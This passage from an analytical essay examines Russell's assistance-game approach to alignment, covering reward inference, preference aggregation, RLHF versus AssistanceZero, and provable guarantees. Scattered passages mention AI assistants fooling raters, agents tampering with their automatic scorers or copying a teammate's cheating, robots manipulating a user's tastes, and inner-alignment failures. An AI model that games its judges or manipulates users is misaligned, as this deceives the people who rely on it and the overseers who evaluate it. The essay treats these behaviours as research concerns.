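Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that a tiny error in the model of human behaviour can be disastrous in the worst case, but they think such cases are contrived. They proved that the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model, provided that people's choices meet a condition. Roughly, the condition is that making chocolate more rewarding never pushes someone who already prefers chocolate towards vanilla. They admit that it fails in some simple navigation problems.

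They tested this by having ten of their Berkeley colleagues try to land a simulated spacecraft. The pilots misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. A program had to infer from their flying where the pad was. It did badly when it assumed the pilots were nearly perfect, but its error fell steadily as the researchers made its model of the pilots more realistic.

This is encouraging, but the program had only one number to learn. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank every option in the opposite order. For example, if tea scores 0.01 higher than coffee under one function and 0.01 lower under the other, the two functions lead to opposite choices despite their nearly identical scores.

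Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that knowing the type of a person's bias matters more than knowing its exact strength. When their robot treated a systematically biased person as merely careless, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. One simulated person was so short-sighted that he walked to a small nearby reward without considering a larger one further away, and the robot concluded that the small one was nearly as good. When the robot knew the type of bias, it usually did much better, even when its estimate of the bias's strength was wrong.

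### What would count as a tolerable error

Suppose β is 1 and habit adds 1.5 to the pull of tea without making Harriet enjoy it any more. She picks tea 73% of the time, which means a total pull of 1, so she would enjoy coffee more by 0.5. If Robbie knows nothing about habits, he makes tea, and she enjoys it 0.5 less than she would have enjoyed coffee. He can make this mistake only when coffee is better by less than 1.5, so she never loses more than that on any one drink.

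How much a bias matters depends on its size compared with the stakes. Robbie can safely ignore a small habit when he makes drinks, but not the pull of cigarettes or of spending money now instead of saving for old age, where the bias may be as large as anything the person stands to gain. The danger grows when he applies what he learned in the kitchen to decisions he has never seen the person make, or becomes so sure of it that he stops deferring to her.

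Chan and colleagues describe why this is hard to measure in an experiment. To check an inference about someone's preferences, researchers need to know the person's true preferences, but they can only find those out by making assumptions about the person's biases. That is why so much of this work uses simulated people.

One way to check preferences inferred from behaviour is to assign the preferences beforehand. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, did this with language models, giving them 24 profiles of concern for themselves, others, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which those concerns conflicted. The researchers inferred preferences and decision errors together, allowing for short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last move and occasional random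 choices. This method predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning, and the inferred preferences broadly matched the assigned ones. The discrepancies are hard to interpret because a model told to care about the environment may not act as if it does.

Researchers could run a similar test on people by paying them according to a secret table of rewards, so the researchers know what each person is trying to achieve. Participants would work under time pressure or with unfamiliar controls, so that they make realistic mistakes. A machine would watch them, infer the table and then act for them in a new task. The researchers would make the machine's model of human error less accurate in small steps, and compare what people earned with what they would have earned without the machine's help.

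If Hong and colleagues are right about ordinary human biases, earnings should fall gradually as the model gets worse. If the cases that worry Skalse and Abate are common, a slight error in the model should sometimes eliminate the earnings, most likely in tasks very different from the ones the machine watched. Payment can't assign the preferences people care about most, such as those about their families, but if a machine failed this test with money, there would be little reason to trust it with those preferences.

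## Whether preferences are the right aim, and whose count

A machine that passed such a test would have learned what Harriet wants. It would still have to decide what to do when her neighbours want something else, when she wants to hurt someone, or when she will want something different next year. Russell discusses these problems in chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, and three years later, in *If We Succeed*, he still listed most of them as open research questions.

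### Loyal robots and altruistic robots

Russell rejects the simplest answer, which is that Robbie should serve whoever owns him. The economist Robin Hanson quotes his argument in a 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. If Harriet doesn't care about other people, a loyal Robbie might steal from online bank accounts for her, and holding her liable would only teach him to avoid detection. He would also find countless legal ways to benefit her at other people's expense, such as cutting in line at the checkout. People mostly leave such loopholes alone because they have some moral sense or aren't clever enough to find them.

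Russell also thinks nobody would buy a robot that cared about everyone equally, since it might abandon its owner to help strangers in greater need. He suggests giving the robot some extra loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to how much the owner paid for it. Society might then have to compensate the owner when the robot helps others.

Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet could bring the stealing back. Suppose Harriet would gain 8 units of utility from a theft and the victim would lose 10. A Robbie who counts everyone equally won't steal, but one who counts Harriet one and a half times scores the theft at 12 − 10 = 2 and goes ahead. But if the victim is rich and would lose only 5, even the impartial Robbie steals, unless he also counts the insecurity that such thefts cause. Anyone who thinks people have a right to their property will object to both robots.

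Hanson also thinks Russell imagines a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the other robots would watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it. Evidence could settle this disagreement, and the early evidence goes against Hanson. In Vaid's 2026 experiments, agents nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. But those agents were on the same side, and robots with rival owners might be stricter with each other.

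### Harsanyi's theorem

Russell leans towards counting everyone and adding up their preferences. According to the study guide SuperSummary, the chapter draws particularly on the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that a few modest conditions lead to a sum. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against this approach, but they set out the theorem that supports it. Its conditions are roughly these:

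- Each person's preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules of consistency, so a utility function can represent them.
- The machine's preferences obey the same rules.
- If everyone prefers one gamble to another, so does the machine, and if everyone is indifferent, it is too.
- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The machine's utility for any outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

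U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The weights stay the same whatever the outcome, but the theorem doesn't specify their size. A machine that gave Harriet a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 would meet all four conditions, so the theorem doesn't rule out the loyal robot. Harsanyi needed a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined someone choosing for a society without knowing which member they would be, and reasoned that they should treat every position as equally likely.

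The fourth condition, that everyone uses the same probabilities, is easy to overlook. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails without it. For example, Harriet is 90% sure that tomorrow will be dry, and her neighbour Ben is 90% sure that it will be wet. Robbie can divide the day between them, which is worth 0.6 to each. Or he can help only Harriet if it is dry and only Ben if it is wet, which is worth 1 to the person he helps and 0 to the other. Both expect 0.9 from the second plan, so both prefer it. But a machine that weights them equally values that plan at 1 and sharing at 1.2, so it chooses sharing against both their wishes. This is reasonable, because one of them is badly wrong about the weather.

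### Is Ben's 3 bigger than Harriet's 1?

Harriet and another neighbour, Asha, each prefer plan X to plan Y by 1. Ben prefers Y by 3. Robbie can add the figures as they stand, or first scale each person's to run from 0 to 1.

| | Harriet | Asha | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, plain sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y, plain sum | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| X, scaled | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y, scaled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

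The plain sum picks Y and the scaled sum picks X. Both are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, because scaling gives Ben a third of the weight. Ben's choices can't show which sum is right. If Robbie multiplied all of Ben's utilities by three, the new utilities would predict the same choices, so Robbie can learn from Ben's behaviour how he ranks gambles but not how much he cares compared with Harriet.

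People do make some of these comparisons with confidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of comparing one person's inconvenience at wearing a mask with another's severe illness. They argue that such comparisons need a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply.

Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, recommends the scale from 0 to 1, which he had proposed for a similar design in 2012. But if Robbie scales over the available options, his decision can depend on an option that nobody wants. If a plan Z is added, worth −9 to Harriet, −9 to Asha and 0 to Ben, then Harriet's and Asha's figures run from −9 to 1, and the gap between X and Y shrinks to a tenth of the scale for each of them. X still totals 2, but Y rises to 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8, so Robbie switches to Y. He could scale over every possible future instead, but then each person's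 weight would depend on the best and worst lives he could imagine for them.

Hibbard also wants to give extra weight to dissatisfied people, an idea he bases on Rawls. Taking the square root of each scaled figure does this. Suppose a compromise is worth 0.6 to each of the three people. Without square roots it totals 1.8 and loses to X, but with them it totals about 2.3 and wins.

This seems fairer, but it breaks Harsanyi's third condition. Suppose the three could instead draw lots for who loses out, so that each had a two-thirds chance of getting 1. They would all prefer that to a guaranteed 0.6. Robbie imposes the compromise anyway, because he scores it higher than the 2 he gives every result of the draw. Whether someone agrees with him depends on whether they care more about how people end up or about their chances, and no experiment can settle that. Hibbard calls his method "a hack" and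 sees no good theoretical answer.

AI companies already combine people's preferences by asking many people which of two answers is better and training a language model on the results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ignores how strongly people feel. With only two options, it is a majority vote, so it would pick X. It can also fail minorities, because the model may learn to overlook a kind of insult that most raters don't notice.

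### When people mislead the machine

Adding up preferences gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Harriet and Asha both convinced Robbie that X was worth 2 to each of them, X would beat Y by 4 to 3. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any fixed voting procedure with at least three possible results either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting what they want.

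Russell and his colleagues looked for a way to discourage people from misleading a robot that helps several of them. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), people first choose between options for themselves, which shows the robot what they like. The robot then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Anyone who wants to mislead it has to choose options they like less, and the paper explores how far this discourages them.

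Suppose that by misleading Robbie, Harriet gains 1 for every hour he works but loses 2 for every hour she works, because she has to keep doing a job she dislikes. If they each work ten hours, she gains 10 and loses 20, so she is better off being honest. If he works a hundred hours and she works ten, she gains 100 and loses 20, so she is better off misleading him. With these numbers, honesty is better for her only if she does more than a third of the work.

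A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) reaches a similar result in general. In games the paper calls "collegial", where people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions, their work reveals their preferences straightforwardly. This answers Gibbard for people who work alongside machines, but the answer gets weaker as machines do more of the work, and Russell expects them to do nearly all of it. Experiments could show how much that matters, since real people may be more honest than the theory assumes.

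### Preferences that may not deserve service

Even a perfect method of adding up people's preferences would be no use if preferences were the wrong aim. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six possible aims for a machine and finds problems with all of them.

| Aim | What Robbie does | A problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Harriet says | He may take her literally, as with Midas |
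| Intentions | What she means | She may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | She may harm herself, wish others ill or settle for too little |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | She could still want to hurt people |
| Interests | What is best for her | Stealing may be in her interest |
| Values | What he morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | People disagree about morality and about who should decide |

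The preferences Russell wants machines to satisfy are somewhere between revealed and informed preferences. He counts what a person would choose if they could see whole lives in advance, and treats their behaviour only as evidence of that. This answers much of the worry about self-harm, because a smoker who would rather live as a non-smoker prefers, in Russell's sense, not to smoke. It doesn't resolve the problem of malicious preferences, or of people who have learned to expect too little.

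Envy is one way malice can enter the sum of people's preferences. Suppose Ben buys a car worth 10 points to him, and three envious neighbours each lose half a point for every point by which he is ahead of them. If Robbie wrecks the car, Ben loses 10 points and the neighbours gain 5 each, so the total rises by 5.

Harsanyi wanted to exclude malice and envy from the calculation altogether. Russell told Quanta Magazine his gut feeling was that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. But envy is hard to separate from ordinary ambition. Harriet may want to win a race, and winning is worth something to her only because others lose. If Robbie ignored every preference about how she compares with other people, it wouldn't understand why she trains.

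Deciding which preferences are harmful requires a moral judgement, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's claim that a machine needs no values of its own. In the reply that Gardels published, Russell calls putting in values "exactly the mistake I am saying we should avoid". He says he just wants machines to bring him the right pizza and not destroy the human race by accident.

This reply works for one person, since Robbie can learn what Harriet wants without wanting it too. It doesn't work for several people, because Robbie also needs a rule for weighing Harriet's preferences against Ben's, and learning what each of them wants doesn't provide one. Asking everyone which rule they prefer only postpones the choice, since Robbie would need another rule to combine their answers.

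Gabriel takes the worry about low expectations from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation. Suppose Robbie has one medical appointment to give. Harriet has had back pain for so long that she values treatment at only 2. Ben, who is used to good health, values treatment for a sore wrist at 5. If Robbie decides by adding up their preferences, Ben gets the appointment.

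Russell could answer that Harriet doesn't know what she is missing. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he says that people are often unsure of their own preferences. He has never tried durian, a fruit that people either love or can't bear, so he can't tell how much he would enjoy a future full of it. A trial month without pain could reveal whether Harriet would change her mind.

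The harder case is someone who sees both lives clearly and still thinks the better one isn't meant for people like her. Gabriel's appeal to interests would help her, because most accounts of wellbeing include health whether or not a person asks for it. But it would also let Robbie overrule her about her own life, which Russell tries to avoid. Researchers could study how often people like her change their minds, but whether to overrule those who don't is a moral question.

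### Preferences that change

A machine can easily satisfy people if it can change what they want. Suppose Harriet loves live concerts, and the best evening Robbie can arrange is worth 6 to her. With a few months of subtle encouragement, he could get her to prefer television, and then give her evenings worth 9 by her new tastes but only 2 by her old ones.

If Robbie the robot serves the preferences Harriet will have later, he will manipulate her. If he serves her present preferences, he will leave her love of concerts alone, but he may also discourage her from taking a course that would teach her to love opera, which bores her now. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, but he doesn't choose. Protecting people's original preferences wouldn't solve the problem either, because newborns have hardly any. Russell thinks children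 acquire theirs partly by a process like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing the preferences that explain how the people around them behave.

Even on a single day, Harriet's experience and her memory of it may favor different choices. In the Carroll interview, Russell describes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Suppose one dental treatment causes pain of 8 for two minutes, and a second causes the same pain followed by a third minute at 4. The second involves more pain in total, 20 instead of 16. But if Harriet remembers the average of the worst moment and the last, she will remember the longer treatment as a 6 and the shorter one as an 8. Robbie has to decide whether to minimize the pain she feels or the pain she remembers.

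Russell proposes that machines learn *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how one's preferences may change. Harriet might welcome the opera course but object to the secret encouragement. Hibbard's design is similar in that it uses models of people as they are today to rate possible futures, including those in which people's values have changed.

This would prevent the crudest manipulation, but meta-preferences can adapt too. Someone brought up to obey may approve of the influences that keep them obedient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that designers need a way to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and that it isn't obvious how to find one. Experiments can measure whether a machine changed someone's tastes and whether that person approves, but not whether that approval makes the change acceptable.

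### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the aim. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that some options can't be compared. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) also puts values first, defining them as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely means to something else. This definition makes it possible to ask people which values guided particular choices.

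Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with norms that suit each machine's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. It would not assume that it knows what Harriet wants, so if she faced a choice between two very different careers, it would help her understand them without pretending to know which was better. It would also refuse to harm other people for her, so it would leave Ben's car alone however great the neighbours' combined envy.

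"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate the norms it follows, partly for practical reasons. Optimising everyone's preferences at once would take an impossible amount of computation, and no company or government able to build such a machine has an incentive to make it impartial. Russell's remark that nobody would buy an altruistic robot supports the point about incentives.

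Russell argues against the loyal robot that a clever machine can obey every rule and still find ways to take advantage of people, and this is also his best argument against norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let machines follow norms that people *would* agree to, as well as those they have agreed to, which could close many loopholes. But to work out what people would agree to, a machine has to know a lot about what they want. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as evidence about values, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which also criticises preferences as an aim, concedes that a machine that can understand them may be a stepping stone.

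Some recent practice resembles the role-based approach. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a written constitution instead of adding up users' wishes. But the company decides what the constitution contains, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against a "tyranny of creator values". Under Nayebi's proposal to build in deference, someone still has to decide whose orders the machine obeys. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people too.

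Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to discover the true morality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on how to compare everyone's preferences. Researchers could test this by asking some groups to negotiate rules for a shared assistant and others to negotiate how much weight each person's preferences should get. They would then show all the groups the assistant's decisions, including ones that went against the participants, and see who still accepted the agreement. The result would depend on who was invited, and animals and people not yet born can't take part.

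## Whether such a machine can be built and what could be proved about it

Even if people agreed on what an assistant should do, engineers would still have to build one that did it. In *Alignment Newsletter* 69, which summarized *Human Compatible* for people already working on AI safety, Rohin Shah agreed with Russell that machines should pursue people's objectives instead of their own, but disagreed about where powerful AI would come from. Russell expected researchers to need several conceptual breakthroughs first, such as machines that really understand language and can build on accumulated knowledge. Shah could imagine powerful systems coming from learning alone, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind were betting on it. Deep learning has since succeeded well enough that any practical version of Russell's proposal now has to work with it.

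### Why it is hard to make a trained network uncertain

Shah later wrote that he thinks assistance games are a great framework but doesn't work on them, mainly because of deep learning. If AI came from planning or search algorithms written by people, designers could put probabilities over Harriet's preferences wherever they wanted. In deep learning, training searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well, and the reasoning happens inside the program it finds. Designers can check how that program behaves on the training cases, but many programs behave the same way on those cases, and only some of them keep track of what people might want.

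Suppose Harriet trains Robbie on a thousand hotel bookings, and he learns to ask her before each expensive one. He may ask because he is unsure what she wants, or he may just have learned to ask whenever a hotel costs more than $200. The training record is the same in both cases. The difference appears when he gets a chance to rent out her flat while she is away, because a habit that covers only hotels would not prompt him to ask first.

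Shah connects this to the *inner alignment* problem, in which a learned program pursues something other than what its training rewarded. He suspected that the problem wouldn't arise for the kind of AI Russell had in mind, so the book gives the impression that a machine with the right objective is safe.

He also has the more practical objection that assistance games need explicit probabilities over everything people might want, and he doesn't expect good techniques for that to arrive before very capable AI does. Robbie could list every combination of 20 yes-or-no preferences, because there are only about a million, but 300 such preferences have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

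Designers can get some useful uncertainty more easily by treating the objective they write as evidence of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design*, a paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that Shah summarises, assumes that designers test a reward function in particular places and keep it if the robot behaves well there. For example, a robot trained to collect gold on dirt and grass might later come across lava. The written reward doesn't penalise lava, but any penalty would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot should conclude that it doesn't know how bad lava is.

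A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava still needs a reason to avoid it. If it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected value will walk straight across. The robot in the paper is also risk-averse, so it avoids the lava. Shah points out that such a robot would also avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one in training.

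### Training on ratings and playing an assistance game

Developers turn language models into assistants partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer.
3. Developers train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

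Learning about preferences happens in the first two steps. In the third, the assistant optimises a score that it has no reason to treat as uncertain.

In an assistance game, one policy both learns and acts. It takes in everything Robbie has seen so far, including what Harriet has done, and gives his next action. Trainers run it through many games in which Harriet has different hidden preferences, and they score it by those preferences. To score well, the policy has to infer Harriet's preferences in each game and have Robbie ask her when asking is worthwhile.

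Shah and nine co-authors, including Russell, compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In their main example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, without knowing which filling they want. Suppose Harriet gets home at 5 p.m. and is equally likely to want apple or cherry. The right pie is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 2, and she loses 1 for each hour she waits. The pastry takes an hour to make, and filling and baking the pie takes another.

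| What Robbie does | Pie ready at | Average value to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the filling and bakes before she gets home | 5 p.m. | 6 |
| Waits for her, asks, then starts | 7 p.m. | 8 |
| Makes the pastry, asks about the filling at 5, then bakes | 6 p.m. | 9 |

A robot that must finish learning before it acts can only guess or wait. Robbie can start with the pastry only if he can act while he is unsure and plan around what he will find out later.

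The same design lets him skip questions that turn out not to matter. Suppose an apple has a 10% chance of containing a worm, and he doesn't know whether Harriet wants bad apples in the bin or the compost. If each question lowers her utility by 0.5, asking only when he finds a worm, rather than in advance, cuts the average loss from 0.5 to 0.05.

Shah and his co-authors show that reward learning is a restricted assistance game, in which the person can only answer questions and the robot must ask them all before it acts. Without the restriction, the best possible policy is at least as good but can be much harder to find, which is a large part of why developers prefer reward learning.

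Some early alignment thinking separated learning from acting even more completely. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan recalls a "very naive" plan to infer human values from a large database such as the internet and then train an AI to maximise them.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell and Dragan co-wrote, adds the objection that RLHF rewards an assistant for whatever raters like, so the assistant can gain by fooling them. RLHF also usually scores one reply at a time, which discourages the assistant from asking a question now to give a better answer later. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by fooling Harriet, because its score depends on her hidden preferences and not on what she says about the result.

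That advantage depends on the trainers knowing the hidden preferences, which they do in a simulation because they chose them. Nobody can look up what a real Harriet wants, so a system that learns from real people needs another source for its score.

### An assistant that learns to build houses

For years researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, typically with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each correct change to a block adds 1 point to both players' scores, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

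An assistant trained with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, could build a house when it knew the plan but was almost no help when it didn't. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place few or none. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may then have a reason to stop the person from working.

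Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess and that Russell had cited in 2022 as an example of deep learning combined with older methods. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through sequences of possible moves, so it needs to know what each move leads to and what it scores. In the building game, what happens next depends partly on the person, and the score depends on a hidden plan. AssistanceZero's network therefore produces four things:

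- a suggestion for the assistant's next action
- an estimate of how much reward is still to come
- the probability of each type of block in each space of the finished house
- a prediction of what the person will do next

The search uses the last two to predict the results of each action. If Robbie is 70% sure that a space should hold brick, placing one is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If he is only 40% sure, placing one is worth −0.2 on average, so he does better to keep watching Harriet.

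The researchers tested each assistant on 1,000 games with a simulated builder, using houses that it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

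When the researchers turned off the search after training and let the network choose directly, it did just as well. This bears on Shah's objection, because training had produced a network that acted like a good assistant without planning ahead explicitly. The scores don't show whether the network was still using its probabilities about the house or had learned responses that no longer depended on them.

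#### Choosing a model of the builder

The assistant had to train with simulated people, so their realism mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half alone and half with help from an experienced player. After ten minutes, the real people had finished 80% of the house. Simulated builders trained purely to maximise reward had finished 99% or more, but they predicted people's actions poorly. Simulated builders that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well, but their small mistakes accumulated, and the best of them had finished only about 41%. The researchers chose a combination of imitation and planning, which reached 75%.

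An assistant with a bad model of the person can do harm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), an earlier Berkeley paper, simulated a robot helping people who were still discovering what they liked. When the robot's model accounted for their learning, its help improved the results of all four kinds of imperfect learner. When the model treated them as already knowing their tastes and just making random errors, they could do worse than with no help.

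#### Comparison with other training methods

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant, AssistanceZero, with two others, using the more realistic builder. The first predicted what the builder would do next and did it when confident, much as coding tools complete a line of code. The second had extra training to imitate the experienced player, which resembles the supervised stage before RLHF. Working alone, the builder needed 245 block changes, compared with 240 with the first assistant and 241 with the second. With AssistanceZero it needed 179, about 27% fewer than alone, and slightly more of the house got finished.

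The experiment was a fairly weak test of the other methods. The imitating assistant learned from only about nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero practised on simulated games with known plans. The researchers also left out full RLHF, because it is hard to judge a single step such as moving left instead of up. So the results don't establish that assistance games beat RLHF. Today's language models also learn from long tasks with automatic checks, as well as from ratings.

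The study with real people is more convincing. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with the human expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

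Here a trained network, working with real users, behaved as Russell hoped. But the task was about as easy as one could choose, because every block is right or wrong, the plan never changes, and the assistant practised on thousands of houses whose plans the trainers knew. The assistant also had no off switch, so the experiment tested whether it would learn from corrections but not whether it would accept shutdown.

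#### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to do the same with language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden preferences would be written descriptions of tasks. One language model would play the user, and another, given the task description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. A coding assistant could instead have to pass tests the user can't see, which would give it an incentive to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed.

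I think this would reward clarifying questions, which is worth having.

Training would still follow the standard model, though, because the assistant would learn whatever satisfies the judge. If the judge has a blind spot, a capable assistant may find it. The agents that tampered with their scorers in recent tests were also scored by an automatic judge. A developer who tried this would want to compare the judge's verdicts with those of users after they had lived with the results for some weeks.

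Other researchers would rather not infer preferences at all, because a slightly wrong reward function can do serious harm. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes giving people more *empowerment*, roughly the ability to affect what happens later. If boxes block two of the four doors in Harriet's hall, Robbie can clear them without knowing which room she wants. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists a later project, co-written by Dragan, that trains language-model agents using this idea. Empowering people avoids much of the difficulty of reading their behaviour, but Robbie would empower Harriet the blackmailer just as readily.

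### A guarantee, and how much it is worth

AssistanceZero works well in tests but has no proven guarantee. A second group at Berkeley, which also includes Russell, studied a simpler game that the same two players repeat many times. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for this game. In each round, Harriet sees what she wants, which may differ from the last round, and acts. Robbie sees only her action and responds. Then both get the same reward.

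The number of possible strategies is the first obstacle. If the office-supplies game has a hundred possible values for a paperclip, Harriet and Robbie have about 10⁴⁹ pairs of strategies to choose from. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the problem has diminishing returns, which lets a computer find a good solution without checking every pair.

Teaching Robbie new signals has diminishing returns in this small example. Harriet rings a bell once or twice, and Robbie brings her a drink. She wants tea on half of the days and coffee on the others. The right drink is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0.4. If Robbie knows no signals, teaching him one for coffee raises her average from 0 to 0.7. If he already knows a signal for tea, adding the coffee signal raises it only from 0.7 to 1.

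The second obstacle is that the players learn separately and can easily confuse each other. In the researchers' solution, Harriet works out a good plan for both of them, acts on her half, and rarely changes the plan. Robbie uses a method that adapts quickly when her signals change, so he has time to catch up before she changes them again.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the average reward will eventually reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Any shortfall from that level shrinks slowly: ignoring some small factors, halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players start with a shared code. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage in every game, unless randomised programs can quickly solve every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. The 3-SAT method that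 AI found in October is faster than people thought possible, but not fast enough to change this result.

In the office-supplies game, the best strategies are worth $69.27 on average, and the learning methods guarantee 63% of that, or about $43.79. Robbie could get Harriet $51.50 by ignoring her and making 50 of each item. The learning methods would probably do much better than their guarantee here, since it has to cover the hardest games too. But "provably optimal" means that no efficient method can guarantee more, which doesn't ensure a good result for Harriet.

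The guarantee's assumptions matter even more. Harriet has to follow the researchers' algorithm, which no ordinary user would. Robbie sees the reward after every round, which he couldn't do in the original assistance game. With a real person, that reward would have to come from something like a rating, which Robbie might gain by influencing. Finally, Harriet's preferences can change from round to round but not in response to what the players do, so the guarantee doesn't cover a machine that changes its user's tastes, as Russell fears recommendation algorithms do. The researchers prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to the players' actions.

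### What "provably beneficial" would require

In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes the kind of theorem he would like to have. It would start from a machine with certain components, connected in a certain way and learning by certain methods. It would establish that the machine's behaviour is very likely to be almost as valuable to people as the best behaviour possible for any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities. The theorem would have to hold however intelligent the components became.

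The theorem Russell has in mind would compare the machine only with others of equal power, because perfect behaviour is almost certainly impossible to compute. It would hold only with high probability, because anything that learns can be unlucky. If a roulette wheel lands on zero forty times in a row, a machine may reasonably conclude that someone has rigged it, even though chance could have produced the same run. Russell also writes that researchers are a long way from proving any such theorem for a really intelligent machine in the real world.

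A proof that Robbie benefits Harriet would need at least these assumptions:

- Her real preferences are among those he considers possible.
- His model of how she acts on them is right, or wrong by no more than the proof allows.
- He calculates correctly, or comes within a known distance of doing so.
- His model of the world covers whatever his actions could affect.
- His hardware and software work as designed, and he can't change them in ways the proof doesn't cover.

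For the first assumption, Russell suggests a prior that can expand. Robbie would start with simple theories of what Harriet wants and add more complicated ones when the simple ones stopped explaining her behaviour. Shah thinks this could work in principle, though it may take too much computation and it isn't clear how it would handle changing preferences. It also relies on Robbie noticing that his theories are failing, which he didn't do with the feather pillows.

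The theorems from Berkeley so far cover parts of the problem.

| Result | What it proves | What it needs from Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction to one planner (2016) | The best strategies depend only on the current state and Robbie's beliefs | She follows an agreed strategy |
| Off-switch theorem (2016) | Robbie never expects to do worse by waiting for her decision | She always decides correctly |
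| Bound on reward errors (2022) | On average, a small error in the model of her choices causes a limited error in the inferred reward | Her choices meet a condition that fails in some simple cases |
| Learning guarantee (2026) | The pair eventually earn at least 63% of the best possible reward | She follows a particular algorithm |

The weakness is in the last column. The mathematics of these theorems isn't in dispute, but each one assumes Harriet is more predictable than any actual person.

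### Proving less about the machine

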